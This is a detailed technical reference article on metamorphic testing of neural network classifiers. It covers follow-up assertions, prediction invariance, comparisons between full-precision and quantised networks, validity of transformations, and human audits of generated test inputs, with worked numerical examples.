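# Follow-up assertions in neural network testing: does a transformed input get the same prediction?

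## What a follow-up assertion checks

A follow-up assertion is an automated test that checks whether a neural network's prediction stays the same when a tester changes the input in a way that should not alter the right answer, such as slightly brightening a photograph. The idea comes from metamorphic testing, which software engineers developed in the late 1990s for ordinary programs. Testers use follow-up assertions to find out whether a network is robust to such changes and whether a compressed copy of a network still agrees with the original.

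A short script can turn a thousand photographs into a million test inputs by rotating, blurring and brightening them, but somebody has to look at each picture to supply the right answer. Software engineers call a procedure that separates correct from incorrect behaviour a *test oracle*, and the difficulty of getting one is the *oracle problem*. In *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, Barr, Harman and colleagues point out that researchers had worked for nearly four decades on generating test inputs but had given much less attention to judging the outputs, which a person often has to do.

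This problem is severe for neural networks. *DiverGet* (Haj Yahmed, Ben Braiek and colleagues, 2022) tests networks that classify hyperspectral images, which record a scene in hundreds of narrow wavelength bands. Labelled hyperspectral images are rare, and in many fields labelling takes money, time and an expert. Experts can also disagree about the expected output in edge cases, as *Unveiling Hidden DNN Defects with Decision-Based Metamorphic Testing* (Yuan, Pang and Wang, 2022) notes.

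### A relation in place of an answer

The standard example is the sine function, which *A Survey on Metamorphic Testing* (Segura, Fraser and colleagues, 2016) uses. Suppose a program returns −0.5365 for sin(12). Few people could say offhand whether that is right. But sin(x) = sin(π − x) for every x, so a tester can run the program on 12 and on π − 12 (about −8.858) and compare the results. If they differ by more than rounding error, the program has a bug, and the tester can detect it without knowing the true value of either. Matching results don't show that the program is correct, because a broken program that returned 0 for every input would also pass.

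In the example, 12 is the *source input*, the original test input, and π − 12 is the *follow-up input*, which the tester makes by transforming the source. The *metamorphic relation* pairs the transformation (replace x by π − x) with the relation that should then hold between the outputs (they are equal). The *follow-up assertion* is the line of code that runs the program on the follow-up input and checks that the relation holds.

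Chen, Cheung and Yiu (1998) introduced the method and its name in *Metamorphic Testing*, a technical report from Hong Kong. They observed that testers usually set aside tests that reveal no error, and proposed using those tests to create new ones. One of their examples is close to what testers now do with neural networks. A faulty program for solving simultaneous equations receives three equations and returns the correct solution. Swapping the second and third equations cannot change the solution, but after the swap the program reports that none exists. Substituting the first answer back into the equations would not have caught the fault, because that answer was correct.

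The sine example and the terms "source" and "follow-up" come from later literature. Segura and colleagues cite earlier work on numerical programs and fault tolerance that checked programs against mathematical identities before the 1998 report did. They credit Chen's report with extending this from identities to relations of any kind. Their example of an inequality is that a search engine should not return more results when the user adds a keyword. A search for "metamorphic" gave about 4.2 million results and "metamorphic testing" gave 8,380, so the relation held.

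For classifiers, the relation is nearly always *prediction invariance*, meaning that the predicted label must stay the same after the transformation. Yuan and colleagues report that tests of image networks use this relation for every transformation. It is also the usual relation for networks that process computer code, where a tester might replace a "for" loop with an equivalent "while" loop. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (Asgari, de Koning and colleagues, 2025) reviews 45 studies of such networks, all of which used metamorphic testing to test robustness.

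### From scores to a label

An image classifier sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes. For each class the network computes a score, which can be any number, positive or negative. A function called *softmax* then turns the scores into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all of them. With c classes and scores s_1 to s_c, the probability of class i is

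p_i = exp(s_i) / (exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) + … + exp(s_c)).

The probabilities are all positive and add up to 1. The *predicted label* is the class with the largest probability. This is also the class with the largest score, because softmax preserves the order of the scores.

An invented network has three classes, ambulance, van and bus. For a photograph of an ambulance, its scores are 2.0, 1.0 and 0.0. Their exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11, so the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 and the label is "ambulance". The tester then brightens the photograph, mildly enough that anyone would still recognise the ambulance. The scores become 1.2, 1.0 and 0.0, and the probabilities become 0.47, 0.39 and 0.14. The assertion passes because the label is still "ambulance".

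The assertion passes even though brightening the photograph has shrunk the *margin*, the gap between the scores of the network's first and second choices, from 1.0 to 0.2. An assertion on labels does not measure this change. If the ambulance score had fallen further, below 1.0, the label would have become "van", and the brightened photograph would have been a *violation*, a follow-up input on which one network breaks prediction invariance.

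### What quantisation does to the scores

Most of the arithmetic in a neural network is multiplying numbers by weights and adding the products. After training, each weight is usually a 32-bit or 16-bit number. *Quantisation* makes a copy of the network that stores the weights, and sometimes the *activations* (the intermediate results that pass from layer to layer), with fewer bits, often eight. The copy takes less memory, runs faster and draws less power, so developers quantise networks that have to run on phones or drones. The *full-precision original* is the trained network before quantisation.

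The core step is rounding weights to a grid. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) gives a simple version in a few lines of code. The code finds the smallest and largest weights in a group, divides the range between them into 2^b − 1 equal steps, where b is the number of bits, and rounds each weight to the nearest grid point. Each weight can then be stored as a small whole number that gives its position on the grid.

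Suppose that the invented network computes its ambulance score from four features of the picture, with the weights −0.6, 0.1, 0.35 and 0.9. Two bits allow four grid points, in this case −0.6, −0.1, 0.4 and 0.9. The outer weights stay where they are, 0.1 moves to −0.1, and 0.35 moves to 0.4. If the features of the source photograph have the values 1, 1, 2 and 2, the original weights give a score of 2.0 and the rounded weights give 1.9. If brightening changes the features to 1, 2, 2 and 1, the original weights give 1.2 and the rounded weights 0.9. To keep the example short, let the rounding leave the van and bus scores alone:

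| Network | Input | Scores (ambulance, van, bus) | Probabilities | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | source | 2.0, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.67, 0.24, 0.09 | ambulance |
| Original | brightened | 1.2, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.47, 0.39, 0.14 | ambulance |
| Quantised | source | 1.9, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.64, 0.26, 0.10 | ambulance |
| Quantised | brightened | 0.9, 1.0, 0.0 | 0.40, 0.44, 0.16 | van |

Two bits is an extreme case that makes the effect easy to see. Eight bits allow 256 grid points, and over the same range no weight would move by more than about 0.003. But a real network has millions of weights, and the small errors pass through many layers before they reach the scores.

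Developers quantise in two main ways. *Post-training quantisation* rounds a finished network without retraining it, so it needs little or no data. If the grid for the activations is fixed in advance, the developer runs a small calibration sample through the network to find their range. *Quantisation-aware training* simulates low-precision numbers during training, so the weights adjust to compensate for the rounding error. Haj Yahmed and colleagues describe this method as more accurate but note that it needs the training data. The distinction affects how a tester interprets a disagreement between the original network and its quantised copy. After post-training quantisation the two differ only by rounding, but after quantisation-aware training the training has also adjusted the weights, and a changed label may be due as much to that as to the lower precision.

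### The same network twice, or two networks once

Write x for a source input, y for its correct label and T for a transformation, so that T(x) is the follow-up input. Write m(x) for the label that a network m predicts for x. Where there are two networks, m_o is the full-precision original and m_q the quantised network. The check on a single network is

m(T(x)) = m(x)

and the check on the pair is

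m_o(T(x)) = m_q(T(x)).

The check on a single network compares its predictions for the original and transformed inputs. The check on the pair is a differential test on metamorphically generated inputs, because it compares the two networks' predictions for the same input.

In the ambulance example, the original network satisfies prediction invariance under brightening and the quantised network does not. The pair check also fails, because the two networks label the brightened photograph differently, which makes it a *difference-inducing input*. The source photograph would not have exposed the problem, because both networks label it correctly. The two checks can also give different results. If the original network had switched to "van" as well, both networks would have broken prediction invariance but the pair check would have passed. *DeepEvolution* (Ben Braiek and Khomh, 2019) presents a tool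 that covers both cases. It transforms images, for example by changing their brightness, and stores every transformed image that either causes a network to behave incorrectly or gets different labels from the original network and its quantised version.

*Differential testing* developed separately from metamorphic testing. In *Differential Testing for Software*, McKeeman (1998) fed the same randomly generated programs to several C compilers and looked for cases where one compiler's result differed from the rest. This too doesn't require a known right answer, but McKeeman warned that two differing results may both be correct, since the C standard lets compilers choose some behaviour. When each input to a classifier has exactly one correct label, if m_o and m_q give different labels to a valid follow-up input (one that still has the meaning of its source), at least one of them is wrong.

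The comparison with compilers is also looser because a quantised network is a rounded copy of its original and inherits most of its mistakes. Barr and colleagues use the term *pseudo-oracle* for a second version of a program that serves as a check on the first, but by their definition somebody has to produce it independently, perhaps a different team working in a different programming language. Comparing a quantised network with its original is closer to regression testing, in which, according to the same survey, the previous version of a program serves as the oracle for the new one. The pair check can show that quantisation has changed something, but it doesn't test whether the original was any good.

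Accuracy figures make it easy to underestimate how much quantisation changes a network's predictions. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, ran the pair comparison on 7,854 ordinary images without transforming them. For one image, the original network, a widely used classifier called ResNet 50, gave "golden retriever" a probability of 0.14 and "cocker spaniel" 0.12. An 8-bit copy gave "cocker spaniel" 0.16 and "golden retriever" 0.12. Another 8-bit copy changed 4.07% of all labels, about 320 images, but its accuracy fell by only 0.15 percentage points because the changes largely cancelled out. It corrected 102 of the original's errors and introduced 114 new ones, which leaves about a hundred images that went from one wrong label to another. The calibration sample mattered nearly as much as the quantisation. Two copies made by the same recipe from different samples of 256 images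 disagreed on 3.44% of the test images.

These were untransformed images, all of them with labels. Follow-up inputs extend the comparison to pictures that nobody has labelled, and the only label still in play is that of the source. Haj Yahmed and colleagues make use of it in the assertion at the centre of their tool, which has two parts:

(m_o(T(x)) = m_q(T(x))) ∧ (m_o(x) = y)

The symbol ∧ means "and". The added condition requires the original network to have labelled the source input x correctly, on the reasoning that a disagreement is weak evidence about quantisation if the original network was already wrong. Checking this needs no extra labelling, because x comes from a labelled test set. However, the whole expression is also false whenever the original network mislabels x, even if the two networks agree on T(x). A tester who counts failures can keep these cases out of the count by first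 selecting the source inputs for which m_o(x) = y, then asserting only that the networks agree on T(x) for those inputs.

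## Choosing transformations that should leave the answer unchanged

A follow-up assertion assumes that the transformation preserves the correct answer, but some transformations change it. A handwritten 6 rotated by 15 degrees is still a 6, but rotated by 180 degrees it becomes a 9. *Enhancing Deep Learning Model Robustness through Metamorphic Re-Training* (Mostafa, Lotfy and Togru, 2024), a course report from the Technical University of Munich, uses these two rotations to illustrate the difference. If a tester allows any angle up to 180 degrees and the network correctly reads the upside-down 6 as "9", the check m(T(x)) = m(x) fails even though the network made no mistake, which is a *false alarm*. An invalid follow-up input can also hide a fault, because the assertion passes if the network wrongly answers "6" again.

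The pair check, by contrast, reports no failure if both networks read the upside-down digit as "9". But at the angles in between, a 6 lying on its side is no particular digit. If the margin is small there, a rounding error can change the label, and the resulting disagreement is weak evidence about the quality of the quantised network. Haj Yahmed and colleagues exclude ambiguous inputs for this reason, since lower precision is bound to change the output somewhere. Keeping only the source inputs that the original network labels correctly doesn't solve the problem, because the rotation creates the ambiguity.

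A classifier returns one of its labels for any input of the right size, even if a transformation has made the image meaningless. In *Models of Computational Profiles*, Merlo, Marhaba and colleagues (2021) fed 60,000 images of random noise to a network trained on pictures of clothing, and it labelled 47,203 of them as shirts.

### Picking the change and its range

Whether a transformation is safe depends on the task. An aerial photograph of a field has no right way up, so rotating it should not change the label. Changing a whole number in program code changes what the program computes, but a network that predicts the types of variables should still give the same answer. Asgari and colleagues take this example from earlier work. The tester has to ask whether a person doing the network's job would still give the same label. It also helps to name a real-world cause of the change, such as a dirty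 lens or a tilted camera.

Almost every transformation has a setting, such as an angle or a brightness factor, and most can change the correct answer if the setting is extreme enough. Merlo and colleagues found their limits by trial and error. They started with a wide range, drew random settings from it, applied them to a subset of the images and looked at the results. If images had lost their meaning or strayed far from the originals, they narrowed the range and tried again until they had a lower and an upper bound. Ben Braiek and Khomh also tuned their ranges by hand.

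If the range is too wide, some images will be meaningless, and if it is too narrow, they will be so close to their sources that they are unlikely to reveal anything new. The right range also depends on the class. A 0 or an 8 still looks the same after a half turn, but a 6 becomes a 9, so a tester who checks the range only on 0s and 8s will set it too wide for 6s. The range has to suit the most sensitive class, or each class needs its own.

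### Measuring how much has changed

Inspecting images by eye is slow, so tools also compute how far each follow-up input is from its source. The simplest bound is a maximum change per pixel, δ, so a pixel with value x stays between x − δ and x + δ. DiffChaser, an earlier tool for finding disagreements between original and quantised networks, limits its added noise this way. The bound works well for noise but poorly for rotation, which can turn a pixel at the edge of a stroke from black to white while the digit looks much the same.

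The *structural similarity index* (SSIM) is closer to how people compare pictures. It compares luminance (average brightness), contrast (the spread of brightness values) and structure (how closely the two patterns of light and dark match), and combines the results into a score that is 1 for identical images. Ben Braiek and Khomh reject any transformed image whose SSIM falls below a threshold. They describe the threshold only as "tuned", so other testers would have to find their own value.

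*Peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR) comes from image compression and measures the average size of the change in decibels (dB):

PSNR = 10 log10(MAX² / MSE).

MAX is the largest value a pixel can take, on a scale that starts at 0. MSE is the mean squared error, the average of the squared pixel-by-pixel differences between the source and the follow-up input. A higher PSNR means a smaller change. Haj Yahmed and colleagues discard anything below 20 dB. At that threshold, 10 log10(MAX²/MSE) = 20, so MAX²/MSE = 100 and the square root of the MSE is MAX/10. The largest root-mean-square error they allow is therefore 10% of the value range, or 25.5 levels on the usual scale from 0 to 255, compared with 1% at 40 dB.

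An invented example shows how badly these numbers can match what a person sees. Take a digit of 28 by 28 pixels, with 100 white pixels (value 255) on a black background (value 0), and change it in three ways:

| Change | Largest change to one pixel | PSNR | 20 dB filter | Still the same digit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lighten the background from 0 to 30 | 30 | 19.2 dB | rejects | yes |
| Rotate slightly, so that 40 pixels switch between black and white | 255 | 12.9 dB | rejects | yes |
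| Turn 7 black pixels white | 255 | 20.5 dB | keeps | perhaps not |

Changing seven pixels in the right place could close the lower loop of a thinly written 5 and make it a 6. A PSNR threshold would accept that image and reject the two harmless ones, because PSNR averages over the whole image regardless of where the changes fall. A limit of 30 on the change to each pixel would correctly accept the lightened background and reject the seven-pixel change, but it would still reject the rotation. Both measures are useful for catching gross damage, but neither can establish that the label is still correct.

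### DiverGet's distortions

Haj Yahmed and colleagues combined most of these methods in DiverGet, their tool for hyperspectral images. They designed the distortions with two specialists in such images, who had worked in the field since 1994 and 2015, and chose ones that imitate defects in the sensor or effects of the atmosphere. The networks classify small blocks cut from a larger image, with two spatial dimensions and one for wavelength. The tool distorts these blocks as follows:

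| Distortion | What it does to the block |
|---|---|
| Dropped line, column or region | Sets all or some of its pixels to the block's highest or lowest value |
| Striping | Shifts and rescales the values along a line or column |
| Band loss | Replaces some wavelength bands with the average of the bands on either side |
| Salt-and-pepper noise | Scatters pixels with the highest or lowest value |
| Gaussian noise | Adds random amounts, mostly small, to the spatial or spectral values of some pixels |
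| Rotation | Turns the block around its central pixel |
| Zoom | Enlarges or shrinks the block around its central pixel |

The tool uses the specialists' knowledge of how these sensors work. For example, the sensors collect an image line by line or column by column, so the tool restricts distortions of pixel values to rows or columns when a real fault would follow that pattern. The developers began with every possible setting for the transformations and narrowed the range wherever the resulting PSNR was generally low. Because a setting within the narrowed range can still produce a low PSNR, the tool also measures the PSNR of each follow-up input and discards those below 20 dB.

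That last filter rejected most random distortions because they damaged the image beyond the limit, even though someone had already narrowed every range. For random draws from these ranges, the median share that passed was between 2.9% and 3.9%, depending on the network, dataset and quantisation method. Under a guided search, it was 68% to 76%. Combining distortions may explain the low pass rate for random draws, but the experiment did not test distortions one at a time.

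The specialists confirmed the 20 dB threshold for picture quality, which the tool's developers took from research on sending compressed images over wireless channels. The "validation rate" that DiverGet reports is the share of inputs that meet this threshold. It does not measure the share that a person would label correctly.

### When mild changes add up

Changes that are each acceptable by PSNR can be unacceptable in combination. Suppose three kinds of noise each cause a root-mean-square error of 6% of the value range. Each alone gives a PSNR of 24.4 dB, which passes easily. If the errors are independent, their squares add, so the combined error is the square root of 3 × 0.06², or 10.4%. That lowers the PSNR to 19.7 dB, and the image fails. Errors in the same direction, such as those from two rounds of brightening, add directly, so two of this size are enough to make the image fail.

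Geometric changes that are safe individually can change the correct answer when combined. A 7 is still a 7 if a tester enlarges it a little or moves it up a little. If the tester does both, the horizontal bar may leave the frame, so that what remains looks like a 1. Ben Braiek and Khomh's tool, DeepEvolution, guards against this. It applies changes to pixel values (contrast, brightness, blur, sharpness and random noise) one after another, then makes a separate image for each geometric change (shifting, scaling, shearing and rotating). No image receives more than one geometric change, because stacking them raises the chance of a picture that would never occur in reality. As a result, the tool can't find failures that need, say, a rotation and a shift together.

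Tambon, Antoniol and Khomh (2021), in *HOMRS*, wanted to keep chains of transformations. They object that thresholds on measures such as SSIM and PSNR apply to one image at a time and don't establish when a transformation as a whole should count as invalid. Their tool instead estimates how uncertain the network is across a set of transformed images, by running the network many times with different neurons randomly switched off and averaging the outputs. It treats chains that leave the network very uncertain as invalid.

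The method is ingenious, but it measures how familiar the images are to the network, not whether their labels are right. An upside-down 6 looks like a 9, and a network may well classify it as one with high confidence. The method could also remove useful tests. Rounding is most likely to change the predicted label when the network gives two classes nearly equal scores, and some of those images will be clear to a person.

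### Likelihood is not validity

Merlo and colleagues measured familiarity directly. In a network trained on Fashion-MNIST, a collection of 70,000 small pictures of clothes, they recorded how active each neuron in the second-to-last layer was on training images of each class. From this they calculated how likely a new activity pattern was for the class the network had chosen, and expressed the result as a distance, with larger distances for less likely patterns. They then compared the distances for training images, test images, random noise and rotated training images, keeping only the rotated images that the network got wrong.

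Training and test images were close together, and noise was far away. The rotated images were spread over a wide range that overlapped with the training images for most classes. Among images that the network labelled as trousers, the average distance was 534 for training images, 1,673 for rotated images and 2,658 for noise. Among those it labelled as sandals, it was 595 for training images and only 675 for rotated ones. (The network labelled no noise images as sandals.)

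A filter that rejected unlikely inputs would therefore discard most of the rotated pictures that the network mistook for trousers and keep most of those it mistook for sandals, regardless of what a person would see in them. The study covered one network, and because it included only misclassified pictures, it doesn't describe rotated images in general. But it gives testers good reason not to rely on likelihood instead of checking the label.

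### What people see in the test images

*When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) reports the most thorough check by people. Riccio and Tonella ran five tools that generate test images and collected only images that a network had misclassified. The source images were handwritten 5s, house numbers showing a 5, and photographs of pizza. They recruited 220 people through a crowdsourcing site, and two of them looked at each image and either chose a class or answered that none applied. The figures exclude images on which the two disagreed.

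Riccio and Tonella call an image "valid" if a person can confidently give it some label from the task. They count separately whether that label still matches the source's. In this reference, a valid follow-up input must meet both conditions. People recognised 96% of the handwritten images as digits, and about 81% of the house numbers. But on average only 38% of the recognisable house numbers still showed a 5, as the source images did, so the network's supposed mistakes on the rest may not have been mistakes.

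The results depended heavily on how each tool made its images. Sinvad, which alters pictures inside a generative model, produced house numbers that people recognised 90% of the time, but only 9% of those kept their label. DeepXplore changes the lighting or covers small patches, which is closer to an ordinary follow-up assertion, and it preserved the label in 92% of recognisable handwritten digits and 79% of recognisable house numbers. DLFuzz, which adds faint noise, preserved 99% of the handwritten labels but only 50% of the house-number labels, even though faint noise should be the safest change. House-number pictures are small and blurred, so some may have been hard to read before the tools altered them.

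Results from later studies of generated images also vary widely. *DILLEMA* (2025) reports that only 1 of 300 randomly chosen images no longer matched its label. In *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* (2026), assessors accepted 11 of 25 handwritten digits that had changed a classifier's prediction. The share rose to 80% when the researchers kept the generator closer to typical images and fell to 68% when they tightened the limit further, but in such small samples that drop is only three images.

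Part of the gap between 1 in 300 and 14 in 25 comes from how the inputs were sampled. *DILLEMA*'s 300 images came from everything the tool had generated, whereas the 25 digits had all changed a prediction, and invalid inputs are more common among failures. Suppose 20 of 1,000 follow-up inputs are invalid and the network fails the assertion on all of them. If it also fails on 30 valid inputs, 40% of the failures are false alarms, although only 2% of the inputs are invalid. If a more robust network fails on only 10 valid inputs, the share of false alarms rises to two-thirds, so testing it well requires a set with fewer invalid inputs.

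An overall figure can also hide poor results for one kind of object. For driving scenes, *DILLEMA* reports that the transformations preserved the road in 98.9% of cases and pedestrians in 84.6%. A missing pedestrian is the error that a tester of driving software would least want to overlook, but the pedestrian figure rests on 13 answers, 11 of them positive, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 58% to 96%.

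Software can do some of this checking if used carefully. Riccio and Tonella tried two automatic validators. Each trains a second network to reconstruct normal images and rejects any image that this network reconstructs badly. The validators agreed with people 78% of the time overall, but on DeepXplore's handwritten digits one of them agreed only 11% of the time. It rejected 65 images that people could read, mostly because the background was no longer pure black, and accepted 18 that they could not. A tester who brightens images would run into the same problem.

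### Text and code

For text, the standard transformation replaces a word with a synonym. The survey *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026) explains that this swap should not change a network's prediction of whether a film review is favourable. But synonyms are rarely exact. "Cheap" and "inexpensive" both describe a low price, but only "cheap" is an insult when applied to a film's special effects.

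The best figures on false alarms in text come from a large study of language models, *Metamorphic Testing of Large Language Models for Natural Language Processing* (2025). The researchers collected 191 metamorphic relations from the literature and implemented 36 of them in a tool, which Cho, Ruberto and Terragni (2026) describe in *LLMORPH*. According to *From Untestable to Testable* (2026), an overview from the same group, about 560,000 tests on GPT-4, LLaMA 3 and Hermes 2 gave an average failure rate of 18%, and up to 80% for some relations. The 2025 paper also reports a manual check of 967 failures, drawn equally from every combination of model, task and relation. On average, 62% were real faults and 38% were false alarms.

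Faulty transformations were the most common cause of false alarms. Others occurred when the comparison of outputs treated two correct answers as inconsistent. For example, a model asked how David Bowie is related to "Space Oddity" may correctly answer "singer" once and "author" the next time. The share of real faults was similar for all three models but varied by task, which suggests that the false alarms had more to do with the relations than with the models. Newer models now outperform all three. If they make fewer real errors on the same flawed inputs, a higher proportion of their reported failures should be false alarms.

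Even a change that looks purely mechanical can alter the correct answer, such as reordering the options of a multiple-choice question when one of them reads "both A and B". Checking text by hand is slow and inconsistent, so *XMutant* (2025) describes using ChatGPT to validate altered film reviews. That is reasonable for a first pass, but a language model checking another model's inputs may misread the same sentences that model does.

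Code has an advantage here because a tester can compile and run it. Replacing a "for" loop with a "while" loop can change a program's behavior. In C, a "continue" statement inside a "for" loop still runs the step that advances the counter, but in a carelessly converted "while" loop it skips that step, so the program may never finish. The converted program still compiles, and only running it on test cases would reveal the change. Asgari and colleagues ask future studies to release validators, report how much transformed code compiles, and examine how combined transformations interact. Until more studies do so, it is hard to know how many reported failures of code models are false alarms.

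### Auditing a sample by hand

None of the automatic filters removes the need to look at some of the inputs. A small audit takes a few hours and goes like this:

1. For each transformation, draw one random sample from all the follow-up inputs and another from the failures. The sample of all inputs shows whether the range is too wide, and the sample of failures shows how many are false alarms.
2. Mix in some untransformed source inputs. If people can't label those either, the transformation is not to blame.
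3. Hide the settings and the network's predictions, as the researchers behind *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation* did.
4. Have two people label each input separately. Ask "Which class is this?" and offer "none" and "unsure" as answers. "Is this a 5?" invites a yes. *HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (2026) treats a high share of "unsure" answers as a sign that the inputs may be nonsensical even to people.
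5. For specialist images, write down the grounds for rejection first. In *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (2025), which used pictures of power facilities, a labeller rejected images with missing structures or severe distortion, and a domain expert then checked that any defect in the source was still there and that no new one had appeared.
6. Count an input as invalid if either person gives a label other than the source's, or answers "none" or "unsure". Dropping the disagreements, as Riccio and Tonella did, removes many of the ambiguous inputs that an audit ought to find.
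7. If too many inputs are invalid, narrow the range, generate new ones and draw a fresh sample.

Finding no invalid inputs in a small sample doesn't show that they are rare. If none of n randomly drawn inputs is invalid, the true rate of invalid inputs could be as high as about 3/n, at 95% confidence. That limit is about 10% for 30 images and 1% for 300.

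## Testing one network for an unchanged prediction

Once a tester has settled on transformations and their ranges, the robustness test itself is a short loop around the check m(T(x)) = m(x):

1. Choose a source input x. It needs no label.
2. Run the network on x and keep the predicted label, m(x).
3. Draw a setting from the transformation's range and make the follow-up input T(x).
4. Discard T(x) if it fails the validity check.
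5. Run the network on T(x).
6. Compare the two labels.
7. Record the source, the transformation, its setting, both labels and both sets of scores, whether the assertion passed or failed.

In pseudocode:

```
tested = 0
violations = 0
for x in sources:
    before = m(x)
    for T in transformations:
        setting = random_setting(T)
        follow_up = T(x, setting)
        if not valid(x, follow_up):
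            continue
        after = m(follow_up)
        tested += 1
        if after != before:
            violations += 1
        record(x, T, setting, before, after)
violation_rate = violations / tested
```

The *violation rate* is the number of violations divided by the number of follow-up inputs that passed the validity check. No filter catches every invalid input, so the rate includes some false alarms. Calculating the rate separately for each transformation is best, because one large rotation can cause most of the violations in an overall rate.

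Before running the loop, the tester should confirm that the network works as its developers intended. In *To What Extent Do DNN-based Image Classification Models Make Unreliable Inferences?*, Tian, Ma and colleagues (2021) took 18 image classifiers from a public collection that supplied the trained networks but not all the code for preparing the pictures. Wrong preparation can make a good network look fragile, so they used a separate toolbox and checked that each network came within 0.7 percentage points of its published accuracy. Running a few source inputs twice can also help. If the same photograph gets two different labels, some random element is still switched on, and a violation may not be due to the transformation.

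Follow-up inputs made from the same source tend to pass or fail together, so the violation rate is less certain than it would be from the same number of independent tests. Suppose a tester makes 50 follow-up inputs from each of 100 photographs and finds 250 violations, a rate of 5%. If the 5,000 tests were independent, the 95% margin of error would be about 0.6 percentage points. But if all 250 violations come from five photographs that fail every time, the tester has found five fragile photographs in 100, and the margin is about 4 points. Resampling whole photographs, with all their follow-up inputs, gives a confidence interval that accounts for this dependence. Asgari and colleagues found that studies of code models rarely report confidence intervals.

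### With and without the source's label

The check m(T(x)) = m(x) is easy to confuse with another one, m(T(x)) = y. The first compares the network with itself and needs no label. The other compares the network's answer with the correct label of the source, which a valid follow-up input shares. When the network labels the source correctly, m(x) = y and the two checks always give the same result. They can differ only on sources that the network gets wrong. For a photograph of an ambulance:

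| Label before | Label after | m(T(x)) = m(x) | m(T(x)) = y |
|---|---|---|---|
| ambulance | ambulance | passes | passes |
| ambulance | van | fails | fails |
| van | van | passes | fails |
| van | ambulance | fails | passes |

(If one wrong label gives way to another, say "van" to "bus", both checks fail.)

If a network calls the ambulance a van both before and after brightening, prediction invariance holds because the label is unchanged, even though it is wrong. Yuan and colleagues count this as a false negative of metamorphic testing and note that catching it would probably require people to label the images. If the label changes from "van" to "ambulance", the network has become right by accident, but the change still violates invariance. This violation is useful because it shows that the network's answer is unstable when the light changes, whether the change corrects an error or introduces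 one.

An invented test set shows how much these figures can differ. A network labels 900 of 1,000 photographs correctly. After brightening, 870 of those 900 keep their label and 30 lose it. Of the 100 photographs it got wrong, 80 keep the same wrong label, 12 become correct and 8 move to another wrong label. The check against m(x) fails 30 + 12 + 8 = 50 times, a violation rate of 5%. The check against y fails 30 + 80 + 8 = 118 times, or 11.8%, but 88 of those photographs were mislabelled before brightening, so only 30 are new errors. Accuracy drops only 1.8 points, from 90% to 88.2%, because the 12 corrections offset some of the new errors.

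The check m(T(x)) = y measures how accurate the network is on brightened photographs, and m(T(x)) = m(x) measures how often brightening changes its prediction. A tester who has labels can calculate both. A tester can also keep only the sources that the network labels correctly, as Haj Yahmed and colleagues do in their pair check. The two checks then give the same result, because m(x) = y for every remaining source, but the result no longer covers the sources that the network mislabels.

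Published results often mix the two. Of the 45 studies of code models that Asgari and colleagues reviewed, 16 report F1 (a score that combines precision and recall) and 13 report accuracy, both of which compare predictions with known labels. Only three report the percentage of predictions that changed, which is the same as the violation rate. Twelve report an "attack success rate". The studies use more than 60 metric names in total, many of which appear in only one or two studies. Two studies that both report robustness may therefore have tested different assertions.

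### Same label, different reason

Even when the network labels the source input correctly, it can give the follow-up input the same label by luck. Yuan and colleagues give the example of a network that tells cats from dogs and will still be right half the time if noise makes it pick a label at random. More generally, if this happens on a share g of the follow-up inputs and the network picks evenly among c classes, the violation rate is g × (1 − 1/c). With g at 10%, that is 5% for two classes and 9.99% for a thousand. A low violation rate is therefore weaker evidence on a yes-or-no task than on a task with many classes. The network's class probabilities may not help much in detecting these lucky matches, since a well-trained network usually gives one class a far higher probability than the others even when the input is noise.

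To find such cases, Yuan and colleagues compared what they call the network's *decisions*, meaning the parts of the image that it relied on. With D₁ and L₁ for the decision and label on the source, and D₂ and L₂ for those on the follow-up input, there are four combinations:

| Decisions | Labels | How Yuan and colleagues classify it |
|---|---|---|
| D₁ = D₂ | L₁ = L₂ | No defect |
| D₁ ≠ D₂ | L₁ ≠ L₂ | Ordinary violation |
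| D₁ ≠ D₂ | L₁ = L₂ | Hidden defect |
| D₁ = D₂ | L₁ ≠ L₂ | Not feasible |

In one of their hidden defects, the network identified an ambulance in the original photograph by its wheels, its siren and the cross painted on its side. On a brightened copy, it still predicted "ambulance" but no longer relied on the siren or the cross. In another case, a network recognised a hovering hummingbird by its head and body. When they turned the picture on its side, the network still predicted "hummingbird" but relied on an upright flower with a similar outline. It made the same prediction after they erased everything except the flower.

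The method finds these regions in three stages. A tool called DeepLIFT estimates how much each pixel contributed to the predicted label. An automatic threshold then separates the pixels that support the label from the rest. Finally, standard image-processing operations fill small holes and delete isolated pixels, which leaves connected patches such as a wheel or a siren. To compare two decisions, the researchers first reversed the movement if the transformation had moved the object. They then calculated the *intersection over union* (IoU), the area that two regions share divided by the total area they cover. For example, two regions of 100 pixels each that share 40 have an IoU of 40/160, or 0.25.

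They checked the regions by editing the images. When they erased everything outside the regions, the label stayed the same in about 96% to 98% of cases, depending on the network. When they masked the regions instead, the label changed in 92% to 100% of cases. The same edits based on DeepLIFT's raw pixels worked only about half the time.

To help set the threshold, Yuan and colleagues then asked fifteen doctoral students with experience in computer vision whether pairs of decisions relied on the same things. Three students judged each of 2,500 pairs. Ten other students judged 2,500 pairs after seeing them for two seconds. Nearly everyone said that the decisions differed when the IoU was below 0.2, so the team adopted 0.2 as the threshold.

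The main experiment, published in 2022, covered ten networks trained on three image collections and used transformations ranging from blurring and rotation to artificial weather. The predicted label changed for about 1.5% of the transformed images. Of the images that kept their label, 20% to 30% had an IoU below 0.2. At these rates, 1,000 follow-up inputs would include about 15 ordinary violations and roughly 200 to 300 inputs that kept their label on a different basis. Finding the latter made the test about four times slower.

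The students judged whether two decisions were the same, not whether the new one was a bad reason for the label, so the 20% to 30% is not a rate of faults. A network that identifies an ambulance by its siren in the original image and by its cross in a blurred copy has done nothing obviously wrong. The result also depends heavily on the IoU cut-off. Yuan and colleagues suggest 0.8 for safety-critical networks, but the highest IoU they found for images repainted in another artistic style was about 0.8, so almost every such image would fail.

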